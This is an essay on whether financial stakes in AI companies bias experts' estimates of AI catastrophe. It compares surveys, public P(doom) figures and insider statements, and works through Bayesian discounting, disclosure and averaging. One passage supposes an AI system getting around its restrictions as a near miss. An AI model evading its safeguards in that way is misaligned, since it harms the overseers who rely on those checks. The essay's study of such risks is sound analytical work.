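Each of these fields had some record to check the experts against. Ullian could count failed rockets, and Cheng and colleagues knew what had happened to house prices. Doctors can run another trial if they distrust the first. No such record exists for AI systems more capable than people. If AI developers' staff gave lower estimates than independent researchers, the gap alone wouldn't show which group was wrong, and both could be.

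The Exxon comparison depends especially heavily on how the company's forecasts turned out. Exxon's internal documents became so damaging because they contradicted its public statements and also proved right. Its scientists could work from a well-understood link between carbon dioxide and temperature, and decades of measurements confirmed their forecasts. Internal documents from an AI company could reveal a similar contradiction between what its experts believe and what it tells the public. But nobody has an equation that turns an AI system's capabilities into a probability of extinction, so a private estimate of 20% could be sincere and still be far too high.

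Personal finances are also weaker evidence of what AI researchers believe. A manager who expected house prices to crash could save money by not buying a second home, but an AI researcher who expected extinction would gain little by selling shares.

Near misses are a more useful parallel, although they can be interpreted in different ways. If an AI system gets around its restrictions and does little harm, its developer might conclude that the remaining safeguards work. NASA's officials reasoned similarly about the eroded O-rings. But not every fault is the first sign of a disaster. As NASA's engineers found and fixed many problems with the main engines, serious failures became much rarer. A near miss is reassuring only if the developer understands what limited the damage.

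The sizes of these gaps don't give us a standard correction for AI estimates. Drug company sponsorship is associated with about twice the odds of a finding that favors the sponsor, and tobacco affiliation with 88 times the odds of one that favors the industry. Estimates by NASA's managers and engineers differed by a factor of about 1,000. This order might reflect how free people were to choose their answer. Trial sponsors have to work with measured results, while the tobacco reviewers could decide which studies to emphasize, and NASA's officials openly preferred "engineering judgment" to calculated probabilities. If so, estimates of AI catastrophe are among those more vulnerable to bias. But these are only three cases, and they measure different things and differ in many other ways.

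The cases people remember are also unrepresentative, because Challenger, tobacco and the mortgage crisis are famous for how much went wrong. Physicists whose careers depended on particle colliders also said their machines wouldn't destroy the Earth, and we rarely hear about them as interested experts because they seem to have been right. Cochrane's review avoids most of this problem by combining many studies of ordinary drugs and devices, and it found a much smaller bias than the tobacco and shuttle cases suggest.

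Finally, the interested experts in these cases all had a reason to see less danger. None of the studies compares people who earn a living from warnings with people who don't, so they provide little evidence about safety researchers or campaigners. The closest evidence is about the public. Neil and colleagues asked 262 residents of Portland, Oregon, many of the same questions as the toxicologists, and the residents were about as divided over whether animal tests predict harm to people. Their trust in a test rose sharply when it was said to show that a chemical caused cancer, even though they weren't paid to see danger.

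## Do people with money at stake in AI give different estimates?

Among AI researchers as a whole, estimates apparently don't differ much by financial stake. In a survey of thousands of them, people working in industry gave the same median estimate as academics. But "industry" covers far more than the few companies with the most to gain, and I know of no survey that compares people who own shares in those companies with people who don't. The evidence on shareholders is mostly a handful of public estimates and what employees have said about themselves and their colleagues.

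### What each kind of stake should do

Owning shares in an AI company could push a person's estimate up or down. Someone convinced that money drives these estimates can therefore explain a 1% estimate as a wish for comfort and a 25% estimate as advertising. If both estimates are as likely under that theory as they would be if money had no influence, the likelihood ratio is 1 and neither estimate supports the theory.

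The charge becomes testable once it comes with a mechanism:

| Suspected mechanism | What we should see | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shareholders want to feel at ease | Anonymous estimates fall after people get shares, most of all among the largest holders | Estimates don't move, or the largest holders become the most worried |
| Companies want to reassure the public | Staff give lower estimates in public than in private | Public estimates are as high as private ones |
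| Companies want to advertise their power | Staff give higher estimates in public than in private, especially before a share sale | People are more frightened in private |
| Shareholders overrate their own technology | They expect faster progress, and therefore more danger | They expect the same progress as everyone else |
| Grants and book sales reward alarm | Estimates rise after the money arrives | Estimates were just as high before |

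Several of these could affect the same person and partly cancel out, so similar averages wouldn't prove that money has no effect.

Shareholders may overrate their own technology, so a financial interest could raise someone's sincere estimate of catastrophe, though people rarely mention this. Portfolio reports that the median member of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. The panel's median estimate for a catastrophe by 2100 is five times as high if progress is rapid as if it is slow. An executive who accepted both estimates but was sure of rapid progress would therefore give a much higher number than a colleague who expected slow progress. Executives have a financial reason to expect rapid progress, but they may also be right, since they see unreleased models and the forecasters in the institute's 2022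 tournament underestimated AI progress.

### Founders, investors and everyone else

People with large stakes in AI companies have given estimates from 0% to 70%, and people without them have covered about the same range:

| Who | When | Position at the time | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marc Andreessen | 2024 | Investor in AI companies | 0% |
| Yann LeCun | 2024 | Chief AI scientist at Meta | Less than 0.01% |
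| Demis Hassabis | 2024 | Head of Google DeepMind | More than 0% |
| Sam Altman | 2025 | Head of OpenAI | More than 0% |
| Benjamin Mann | 2025 | Co-founder of Anthropic | 0–10% |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | Head of Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Elon Musk | Undated | Owner of xAI | 10–30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2023 | Employee of OpenAI | 70% |
| Median superforecaster | 2022 | Forecaster | 0.38% |
| Nate Silver | 2025 | Statistician and writer | 5–10% |
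| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | Professor | 20% |
| David Krueger | Undated | Professor | 75% |

Kokotajlo's number comes from *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of Yudkowsky's book about AI. He also called people whose estimates were below about 20% "very unreasonable". The same page quotes Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, who in 2023 put her chance of dying from AI before 2100 at about 20%. The website exists to warn people, so it is useful for finding worried employees but not for estimating how common they are.

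The table mixes different kinds of stake. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, so his stake was mainly his job, his reputation and his other investments.

We can avoid picking examples by using the public list of 39 estimates. Nine of the people on it were founders, employees or investors at a company developing advanced AI when they gave a usable number: Andreessen, LeCun, Mann, Hubinger, Amodei, Musk, Legg, Leike and Mostaque. Counting ranges as their midpoints, their median is 17.5%, compared with 27.5% for the 28 others. We left out Altman and Hassabis because "more than 0%" is too vague to use. Moving from one median to the other would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.8, which is small compared with the disagreement inside each group.

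The two groups differ more in their highest estimates. None of the nine gave an estimate of 70% or above, but ten of the 28 others did. If these high estimates were spread at random among all 37 people, a group of nine would have none only about 4% of the time.

I wouldn't put much weight on this, because it depends on how we classify two people. Kokotajlo had already said 70% while he worked at OpenAI, and Connor Leahy was running Conjecture, an AI start-up, when he said 90% or more. If we count both as having a stake, two of the 11 people with stakes are at 70% or above, compared with eight of the 26 others. Chance could easily produce that difference, and so could self-selection. These 39 people are on the list because they said a number in public and someone wrote it down, so they aren't a random sample.

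The most worried people have interests at stake too. Yudkowsky has a book to sell, and Dan Hendrycks, Krueger and Max Tegmark lead or helped to found organizations that warn about AI. Book sales can't have caused Yudkowsky's view, because he formed it long before the book came out in 2025. According to the Los Angeles Times, he originally expected AI to be friendly and later changed his mind.

Hendrycks is a stronger example of someone whose estimate may have been biased by financial interests. His estimate was about 20% in 2021 and over 80% in 2023, and in between he co-founded the Center for AI Safety, which depends on donors who take the danger seriously. Going from 20% to 80% requires evidence that is 16 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. ChatGPT and GPT-4 also came out in those years, and many people found them alarming. But the mean estimate among researchers in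 *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* was 16.2% in 2023, barely up from 15.7% in 2022. Hendrycks may have understood something that other researchers missed. He may also have co-founded the center because he was becoming more worried. His history alone can't show whether his career influenced his estimate or his estimate influenced his career.

### Industry and academia

The 2023 survey by AI Impacts is the best source for a comparison by employer, because it is large and anonymous. Its appendix reports a median of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment among respondents in industry, and also 5% among academics. Respondents also divided 100% between five possible long-run effects of machines that can do every task better than people. These were the median answers:

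| Long-run effect on humanity | Academia | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extremely good | 10% | 12.75% |
| On balance good | 25% | 30% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 5% |

Researchers in industry were somewhat more hopeful about the benefits and, at least at the median, no less worried about disaster. This is some evidence that working in industry doesn't make researchers in general much less worried.

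Comparing industry and academic respondents hardly tests whether financial interests bias estimates at the leading AI companies. Most AI researchers in industry work elsewhere, and some academics consult for AI companies or own shares in them. Suppose one in ten industry respondents worked at a frontier company, and that 45% of all industry respondents would have answered 10% or more if money had no influence. If owning shares had then pushed every frontier employee's answer below 5%, the 45% would have fallen to about 40%, and the industry median would still have been 5%. Medians are even less sensitive to such shifts because respondents tend to choose round numbers.

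Estimates differed more by how much thought respondents had given the subject. Those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" had a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. Another table in the paper shows that 71% of the first group gave "extremely bad" more than a 10% chance, against 34% of the second. This contradicts the median reported for the first group, so I suspect a labelling mistake. Field also found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. A comparison of employers therefore also needs to account for how well their staff know the arguments, because a difference in knowledge could be mistaken for an effect of money.

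Other surveys with some breakdown by employer, such as Bensinger's and Field's, are much too small to settle the matter, and Field didn't publish anyone's P(doom).

Some larger panels are better mixed for such a comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes staff at frontier companies, but the 2026 figures given earlier are medians for the whole panel. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* recruited experts from industry, academia, government and civil society in 37 countries. They qualified through work experience or research related to AI, much of it on governance and risk, so even those from industry may differ from the typical employee with shares.

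### What insiders said in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he had been at Anthropic for four months, and that employees who leave before six months keep none of their shares. Coxon told her he would no longer gain anything if Anthropic's valuation rose.

Coxon would have been richer if he had stayed another two months, so it's hard to believe that he was promoting Anthropic's shares. He also accused OpenAI, in which he still owns equity, of acting irresponsibly, which was unlikely to raise its value. The resignation did bring him fame, and his post had over 115 million views within two days. I think he was probably sincere, but that doesn't tell us how likely catastrophe is, and he gave no probability himself. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise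 safety to stay ahead, but he was worried about what competition would make it do later.

Coxon made two claims about his former colleagues that relate more directly to money. According to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, he said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. If that is common, the companies are reassuring the public rather than advertising their power. But he named nobody and gave no numbers. People may also exaggerate their fear in private to fit in at a company whose staff take catastrophe seriously.

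Coxon also claimed that many people at OpenAI haven't understood what is at stake for civilization, while people at Anthropic have. Employees of both companies stood to make a lot of money from stock market listings, so if he is right, money is a poor explanation for the difference. More likely, the two companies attract different people, or colleagues influence one another.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, backed Coxon within a day and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Axios reports that the post came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and that many people saw it as either a blunder or deliberate marketing.

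The admission that there is no plan doesn't fit the marketing theory well. An advertiser might call a product dangerously powerful, but would normally add that the company knows how to control it. Hubinger's follow-up fits better, because he called the risk from current models "low" and said the danger lay in future systems that improve themselves. That would reassure customers while still suggesting that the company's technology will become extremely powerful. But someone who sincerely believed it would write the same thing. Without an estimate from before he joined Anthropic, or one from an anonymous survey, we can't tell how his stake affected his estimate.

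Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. At most start-ups, the most senior people also own the most shares. If owning shares made people less concerned, the most senior employees should be the least concerned, so Marks's account is the best insider evidence against that effect.

Marks's observation has a serious weakness as evidence, though, because the people who joined Anthropic first were probably already unusually worried. Disagreements about safety were one reason its founders left OpenAI. Suppose a founder's estimate fell from 50% to 30% because of her shares, while a recent hire's has always been 10%. The founder would still be more concerned than the recent hire, so Marks's observation would be correct even though money had biased her. Marks also works on safety and presumably hears most from colleagues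 who share his concerns.

By July 2026, more than 1,300 people at AI companies had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development, CBS News reports. The signatories included co-founders of AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times. Andreessen's charge that such people want rules to keep out competitors doesn't fit the letter well, because slowing the most advanced AI development would mainly slow the companies already doing it, though a leading company might still prefer a slower race. We can't infer the signatories' estimates from the letter, since a person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% has ample reason to sign it.

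The Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit reported in *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı* that Anthropic planned to tell potential investors in its share sale that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks. Even if the report is accurate, the warning would be weak evidence of anyone's beliefs. Companies selling shares list a wide range of risks, partly because investors can sue if a company leaves out one it knew about.

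Some insiders accept that outsiders have reason to doubt them. SMARTmania reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, in an interview for Palisade Research, invited viewers to be suspicious because an AI company pays her. Her openness doesn't remove the conflict of interest, but it suggests she isn't trying to hide it.

Several of these accounts suggest that bias may show up less in people's P(doom) than in their beliefs about their own company and its rivals. An executive who doubts that AI is safe can still justify building it if she believes the world is better off with her company building it than a rival. Coxon told Mills that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helps to justify pushing ahead. Yeni Akit reports a similar remark by Kokotajlo, that senior people at the companies see themselves as the good side and think stopping would make things worse. If money mainly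 biases beliefs about rivals, surveys could find ordinary estimates of extinction risk at companies whose staff are badly biased about their own role.

### Did estimates change when people left?

If shares or a salary had been holding down people's estimates, we would expect those estimates to rise after they left their companies. Kokotajlo is the clearest case because he gave estimates both before and after leaving. When he quit OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected this to cost him his equity. His estimate was 70% in 2023 and 70–80% in 2025. A rise from 70% to 75%, the midpoint of the later range, is the change that evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 1.3 would justify.

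So his stake apparently hadn't been lowering his estimate by much. But OpenAI later said that former employees could keep their vested shares, so he may still have had a financial interest in the company in 2025. He was also prepared to give up the money, so he is the kind of person we would expect it to influence least.

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how this would affect the company. That is good evidence that a job can limit what someone says. It's much weaker evidence that a job changes what someone believes, because he had become more worried while Google was still paying him. I don't know of any estimate he gave while at Google to compare with his later ones.

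Paul Christiano gave his estimate of about 50% (46% before rounding) in 2023, after he had left OpenAI. He joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee on 9 September 2026. He sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). His new role evidently didn't stop him from warning people. We can't tell whether his estimate changed, because "meaningful" could describe 5% or 50%.

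Mills points out that other researchers have resigned over safety, particularly from Google, but after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested, so they gave up less than Coxon did. Those who kept their shares also can't show whether an estimate changes when the financial interest ends.

### Studies that would settle it

An obvious study would ask employees for their estimates shortly before and shortly after their shares vest. The results would need careful interpretation, because someone who expects to receive shares in a month already has a reason to hope that the company does well. After vesting, employees no longer risk losing those shares if they quit or get fired. If estimates given under their own names rose at that point while anonymous ones stayed the same, employees had probably been publicly understating the risk to protect their shares. To test whether owning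 shares changes what people believe, researchers should collect anonymous estimates before people apply for the job, after they are promised shares and again after they sell them.

People choose when to sell, and some may sell because they have become more worried. If a company let employees sell some of their shares but had more sellers than buyers, it could solve this problem by choosing the sellers by lottery, and researchers could compare them with the employees who had to wait. Market-wide price changes would also help. When share prices fall because interest rates rise, employees with large holdings lose much more than employees with small ones, although nobody has learned anything about the danger of AI.

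Separating what people believe from what they say publicly is easier. Researchers could ask a company's staff for their estimates and randomly tell half of them that the answers will appear under their names. Lower named answers would mean that employees were reassuring the public, and higher ones would mean that they were advertising. The company would have to agree not to punish anyone for their answers, and the staff would have to believe it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how simple the questionnaire can be, since attendees answered the same question before and after the event. A before-and-after study needs a comparison group, because news about AI can change everyone's estimates between the two dates.

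These studies wouldn't have to be very large to find a large bias. The middle half of researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey ranged from 1% to 25%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 1.1 on the base-10 log-odds scale if the answers form a rough bell curve. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about this many people:

| Size of the bias | People per group, asked once | People per group, asked before and after |
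| --- | --- | --- |
| Like tenfold evidence (10% becomes about 1%) | 20 | 4 |
| Like evidence with a ratio of 1.5 (10% becomes about 7%) | 640 | 130 |

The last column assumes a correlation of 0.9 between people's two answers, and four people per group is too few to trust. Respondents would also need a way to give very small probabilities instead of 0%. But a few dozen employees in each group would be enough to test the claim that owning shares lowers someone's estimate from 10% to 1%. Detecting a bias as small as the one Moore and colleagues found among auditors would take hundreds of employees, and might be difficult even with a company's full cooperation.

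Researchers could study the opposite stake through grants for AI safety. A funder could ask all its applicants for an estimate, choose grantees at random from those whose applications it rated about equally, and ask everyone again a year later. If only the successful applicants became more worried, the grant would be the likely cause. But they would also have spent that year reading about how AI might go wrong, so to isolate the effect of the money, the funder should pay some of them to work on a subject unrelated to catastrophe.

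## How much should a reader discount an interested expert's estimate?

Suppose an expert who owns shares in an AI company says that the risk of catastrophe is low. Someone who concludes from her financial interest that the risk must be high commits a version of the genetic fallacy, which means judging a belief by its origin instead of the evidence for it. Lander University's *Introduction to Logic* lists a similar fallacy, the circumstantial *ad hominem*, the mistake of treating a belief as wrong or unproved because its holder's circumstances probably bias their judgment.

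The opposite mistake is to take her estimate at face value. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that people generally discount advice from biased advisers too little, even after the advisers disclose their conflicts of interest.

Where a belief came from can still be a good reason to trust or doubt it. The philosopher Klement argues that people can reason well or badly when they use a belief's origin to support or discredit it, but that they are far more likely to succeed when supporting it. This may be partly because a bad origin usually just removes a reason for believing something. If someone draws a P(doom) out of a hat, the number isn't evidence about AI, but it could still be right.

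How much an expert's motive matters depends on whether the reader can check the expert's argument. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen imagines taking part in a trial of a drug that ruins people's algebra without their noticing. He has swallowed a pill with a 50% chance of being the drug, so he should be much less confident than usual in his answer to an algebra problem. Someone who can solve the problem themselves can ignore the pill, but someone who can't do algebra and has only his answer to go on should care about it a great deal. Most readers are in that second position when an AI researcher gives a P(doom).

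### A worked example

Suppose the risk is either low or high, a reader thinks the two are equally likely, and each expert says only "low" or "high". An expert with no stake says "low" 80% of the time if the risk is low and 20% of the time if it is high. Her answer of "low" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, which raises the reader's probability that the risk is low from 50% to 80%.

Another expert gains if people think the risk is low. He says "low" 95% of the time if the risk is low and 70% of the time if it is high. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.7, or about 1.4, so hearing him say "low" should raise the reader's probability that the risk is low from 50% to 58%. A reader who instead concludes from his stake that the risk is high moves in the wrong direction.

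If the same expert says "high", the reader should take more notice. He says "high" 30% of the time if the risk is high and 5% of the time if it is low, so the likelihood ratio is 6 and the reader's probability that the risk is high rises to 86%. This statement goes against his interest, and here it counts for more than the same statement from the expert with no stake.

If an expert gains from alarm instead, everything reverses:

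| The expert says | No stake | Gains from "low" | Gains from "high" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Low" | 80% for low | 58% for low | 86% for low |
| "High" | 80% for high | 86% for high | 58% for high |

A reader who starts with a 10% chance that the risk is high should lower it to 2.7% if the expert with no stake says "low", but only to 7.6% if the expert who gains from saying "low" says so. If that same expert says "high", the reader should raise the 10% to 40%.

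The 95% and 70% figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI experts. But the reader can use the same calculation without knowing whether the expert is lying, has talked himself into his view or got his job because he already held it.

A statement against interest deserves extra weight only if the stake suppresses a larger share of false alarms than of justified ones. Suppose an expert with no stake says "high" 80% of the time if the risk is high and 20% of the time if it is low. A second expert's stake makes her say "low" three quarters of the time without looking at the evidence, and otherwise she answers like the first. She then says "high" 20% of the time if the risk is high and 5% of the time if it is low. Both experts are four times as likely to say "high" if the risk is high as if it is low, so her warning deserves the same weight as the first expert's. It could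 deserve more if people need unusually strong evidence before they will say something that costs them money.

The statement also has to be against the speaker's interest. A warning from someone at an AI company might advertise the company's technology. If it does, it belongs in a different column of the table.

### When the direction of the bias is unclear

Suppose the reader knows that an expert has a stake but thinks the stake is equally likely to favour either answer. Averaged over the two kinds of interested expert, the chance of hearing "low" is 62.5% if the risk is low and 37.5% if it is high. Hearing "low" therefore raises her probability that the risk is low to 62.5%, and hearing "high" moves her equally far the other way. She should give the answer less weight, but has no reason to correct it upwards or downwards.

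Even when a reader doesn't know which way a stake biased an expert, accounting for it can change a very low or very high estimate a lot. Suppose an expert says 1%, and the reader would accept that number if it weren't for the stake. She thinks the stake either multiplied or divided the expert's odds by ten, but she doesn't know which. Without the stake, the expert would have said either 0.1% or 9.2%. If both are equally likely, the reader's own estimate should be their average, about 4.6%. For the same reason, an estimate of 99% would fall to 95.4%, while an estimate of 50% wouldn't change.

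Readers should decide how much to discount an expert's estimate before they hear it. Otherwise they may be tempted to treat every estimate they disagree with as a sign of bias. Elga (2006) describes a similar absurdity in *Reflection and Disagreement*, in which a person concludes that they are better than an adviser just by counting their disagreements and assuming the adviser made most of the mistakes.

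Elga does allow for claims so strange that they count against the person making them. If his weather forecaster told him it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude that she was crazy. But about a quarter of AI researchers in the 2024 survey gave 1% or less, and about a quarter gave 25% or more, so neither answer is strange enough to count against the person who gave it. Even so, people on both sides of the argument about AI sometimes treat the other side's estimates as if they were that strange.

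### Beliefs with irrelevant causes

An expert with a stake also has to decide how much to trust her own estimate. Philosophers have discussed this as the problem of irrelevant influences, which are things that affect what someone believes but have no bearing on whether the belief is true.

*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) begins with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, roughly the difference between statements true because of what their words mean and statements true because of how the world is. Harvard students tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed Cohen, because having studied at Oxford was no reason to think the distinction was sound.

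Some causes of a belief are harmless because they are also reasons for it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example that he believes a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. A salary from an AI company is different because it isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

According to Vavova, White thinks that discovering an irrelevant cause of a belief is worrying only because of something else it reveals, such as disagreement. On this view, Cohen should worry that capable philosophers at Harvard disagreed with him, but where he studied gives him no further reason for doubt. Similarly, a researcher with shares in an AI company should worry that well-informed people without shares give higher estimates, but the shares themselves would give her no further reason.

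Vavova replies that disagreement and irrelevant influences are two kinds of evidence that you have made an error, and you can have either without the other. If a dictator brainwashed everyone into the same belief, nobody would disagree, but anyone who found out would have good reason to doubt the belief. Likewise, if every AI expert owned shares in an AI company and they all put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, the shares could still have biased them.

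Her main example is an experiment on pet therapy. You read some data and become convinced that pets help chronically ill elderly patients. Then the experimenters tell you that they used hidden images to push half of the participants towards one reading of the data, and that they can't say whether you were one of them. It would be silly to reply that pet therapy does work, so you must have been in the other half, because you would be using the belief in question to show that nothing had distorted it.

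She therefore proposes that people should become less confident in a belief to the extent that they have good *independent* reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief or on the arguments that led to it. Christensen defends a similar rule for disagreements. In his example, he and a friend work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and he gets $43 while she gets $45. If they have been equally reliable in the past, he can't dismiss her answer just because his own calculation gave a different one.

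White objects to a stricter rule, under which people can keep a belief only if they have independent reason to think they are reliable. That rule would lead people to doubt nearly everything, since nobody can prove their own reliability without relying on some of their own beliefs. Vavova agrees, and her rule applies only when someone has a positive reason to suspect an error. So the mere possibility of an unnoticed bias doesn't require anyone to change their P(doom). But owning a million dollars of shares in an AI company is a reason to suspect an error, because experiments have shown that stakes like this can affect judgment.

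### When your own estimate suits your income

Lena, the invented researcher who owns shares and says 1%, can't rule out bias by rechecking her arguments, because the shares might have affected the judgment she would use to check them. She also can't rely on feeling unbiased, because the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments noticed little of their own bias.

Suppose that after reading about those experiments she thinks it equally likely that her shares had the effect of tenfold evidence against catastrophe and that they had no effect. Her estimate should be 9.2% in the first case and 1% in the second, which averages to 5.1%. She can make this correction without deciding whether she is biased, but she needs some idea of the direction and size of the effect. As Vavova points out, people generally can't correct for an influence without knowing how it influenced them.

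Lena could argue that her stake distorts her judgment less than other people's stakes distort theirs. Vavova allows this kind of argument if it doesn't depend on the disputed belief. For example, Cohen could have worried less about Oxford if he had known that Harvard's professors were much more charismatic, and so more likely to sway their students. A safety researcher might similarly say that shares worth millions distort judgment more than a modest salary does. This argument doesn't depend on any view about AI, but it requires evidence that bigger stakes cause more bias, which Moore and colleagues' experiments were too small to provide.

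The best time to consider how a job might bias your estimate is before you take the job. Philosophers have proposed that your current credence should match the credence you expect to have later. If you know that tomorrow you will think rain is 25% likely, you should think so now. Elga describes an exception. Bob expects that by midnight he will be drunk and confident that he can drive perfectly well. He shouldn't share that confidence now, because he has reason to distrust his later judgment.

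Suppose Lena's estimate is 10% before she joins the company, and she expects it to be about 5% after a year there. If she expects the drop because she trusts what she will learn, her estimate should already be about 5%. If she thinks the shares and friendly colleagues will lower her estimate, she is in Bob's position. She could write down her estimate and reasons before she starts, then compare them with what she thinks a year later.

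Lena may also be unsure whether her shares have affected her at all. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, discusses "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant factor worries people but doesn't justify giving up the belief. Yarandi argues that they can still have a practical reason to act on the worry. Lena might keep her estimate of 1% but ask someone without shares to decide whether the company's next model is safe to release.

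Vavova's rule doesn't apply when everything a person believes rests on the belief being questioned, because they then have nothing independent to judge it by. This exception doesn't cover someone whose whole view of AI depends on thinking of it as a tool. The evidence that stakes distort judgment comes from auditors, debaters and people pretending to be lawyers, so they can accept it whatever they think AI is.

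### Does disclosure help?

Virtually every policy for dealing with conflicts of interest includes disclosure, according to Loewenstein, Cain and Sah in *The Limits of Transparency*. Disclosure seems hard to object to, since readers can't discount an estimate correctly if they don't know about the expert's stake.

Disclosure can also change the advice. Cain and colleagues found that advisers may exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict. Some feel that they have been fair and now have moral permission to exaggerate (moral licensing), and others exaggerate deliberately because they expect people to discount what they say (strategic exaggeration). *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in two further studies.

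The worked example shows how disclosure can leave a reader worse off. Before disclosure, a reader who knows nothing about the expert's stake hears him say "low" and puts the probability that the risk is low at 80%, when the right answer is 58%. Suppose that after disclosing his stake, the expert says "low" 98% of the time if the risk is low and 90% of the time if it is high. The right answer is now 52%. If the reader lowers her estimate only from 80% to 75%, she is slightly further from the right answer than before. But if she discounts properly, disclosure helps her even though the advice has become less informative.

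Later researchers disagree about how often disclosure backfires. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge some experimental evidence that feedback, sanctions and social norms reduce the harmful effects of disclosure. But they argue that positive results often don't carry over to real life, because disclosure works best when it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. If they are right, disclosure should help less with estimates of AI catastrophe, because most interested experts probably believe what they say.

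An adviser's reputation might also keep exaggeration in check. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, tested this with an experiment in which advisers told clients about the values of jars of coins and had an incentive to make one jar sound more valuable. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers have to compete for clients. Competition is less likely to keep AI experts accurate. A client can count the coins in a jar, so a dishonest adviser can lose business, but nobody can check a P(doom) this way. An expert can also compete for attention by being reassuring or alarming just as well as by being accurate.

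None of this is a good argument for hiding financial stakes, but it does suggest that "owns shares in an AI company" is a poor disclosure, because readers can't tell from it which way the shares would push an estimate. Disclosing when the expert got the shares and what she estimated before then would be much more useful.

### Averaging many estimates

Averaging gets rid of errors that differ from person to person, but keeps the ones that people share. If everyone's estimate has the same bias *b*, plus individual errors with a standard deviation of *s*, then

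error of the average ≈ b ± s/√n

where n is the number of people. AI researchers' estimates have a standard deviation of about 1.1 on the base-10 log-odds scale. Suppose all of that spread is individual error, that without any bias the average would be 10%, and that a shared bias lowers everyone's log-odds by 0.5, like evidence against catastrophe with a ratio of about 3. A survey of 1,000 people would give an average of about 3.4%, with a 95% margin of error from roughly 3% to 4%. The survey would look very precise, but its whole range would be far below the unbiased answer.

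Christensen discusses a simpler example from the philosopher Thomas Kelly. One person gives a claim a probability of 70% and another gives it 90%, although their evidence supports only 20%. If they split the difference, they end up at 80%, and it would be odd to call that reasonable. Christensen answers that they have responded correctly to their disagreement but not to the evidence they started with. A reader who sees only the two estimates can't tell that both are far too high.

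Including people with opposite stakes helps if their biases are about the same size. If one group is biased by −0.5 and the other by +0.5, giving the two groups equal weight removes the bias. But if nine out of ten experts are in the first group, a simple average over people will still be biased by −0.4. Nobody has measured these biases among AI experts, so a reader who gives the groups equal weight could be overcorrecting.

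Agreement can also justify an estimate more extreme than the experts' average. Christensen considers someone who is 92% confident in a claim, having already allowed for his own mistakes, and then learns that an equally reliable friend is 91% confident. He should become more than 92% confident, because her answer makes it less likely that he made a mistake. This holds only if she reached her answer independently. In the worked example, ten experts who gain from "low" all say "low". Their answers would raise the reader's confidence in "low" to 95% if they judged independently, but only to 58% if nine of them were repeating the tenth.

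The choice of average can matter just as much. If three experts say 0.1%, 1% and 50%, the mean is 17%, the median is 1%, and averaging their log-odds gives 2.1%. Someone who wants a particular answer could choose the average that gives it, so readers should be suspicious if an unusual method appears only after the estimates are in.

### Rewards when the event can't pay out

Nobody could collect winnings for correctly predicting human extinction, so one way to reward honesty is to pay the pessimist first. For example, she receives $100 today and pays back $200 in ten years if humanity has survived.

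But this bet is the same as a loan at about 7% interest a year. She would also have to repay a bank loan only if humanity survived, so if a bank will lend to her at 5%, she should turn down the bet even if she is almost certain of doom. Her choice depends partly on her credit and on how soon she wants to spend the money, so a refusal doesn't show that she is exaggerating.

Scoring experts on how well they predict one another's answers, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in 2022, avoids having to wait for the outcome but can't detect a bias that most of them have in common. If nearly everyone says 1% because they own shares in AI companies, the forecasters who predict that answer will score best.

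Rewards for accuracy work much better for questions about the next year or two, such as whether a model will pass a particular test. But an expert who shows little bias on those questions could still be heavily biased when estimating the chance of catastrophe, because nobody can score that estimate.

### Reasons and short-term predictions

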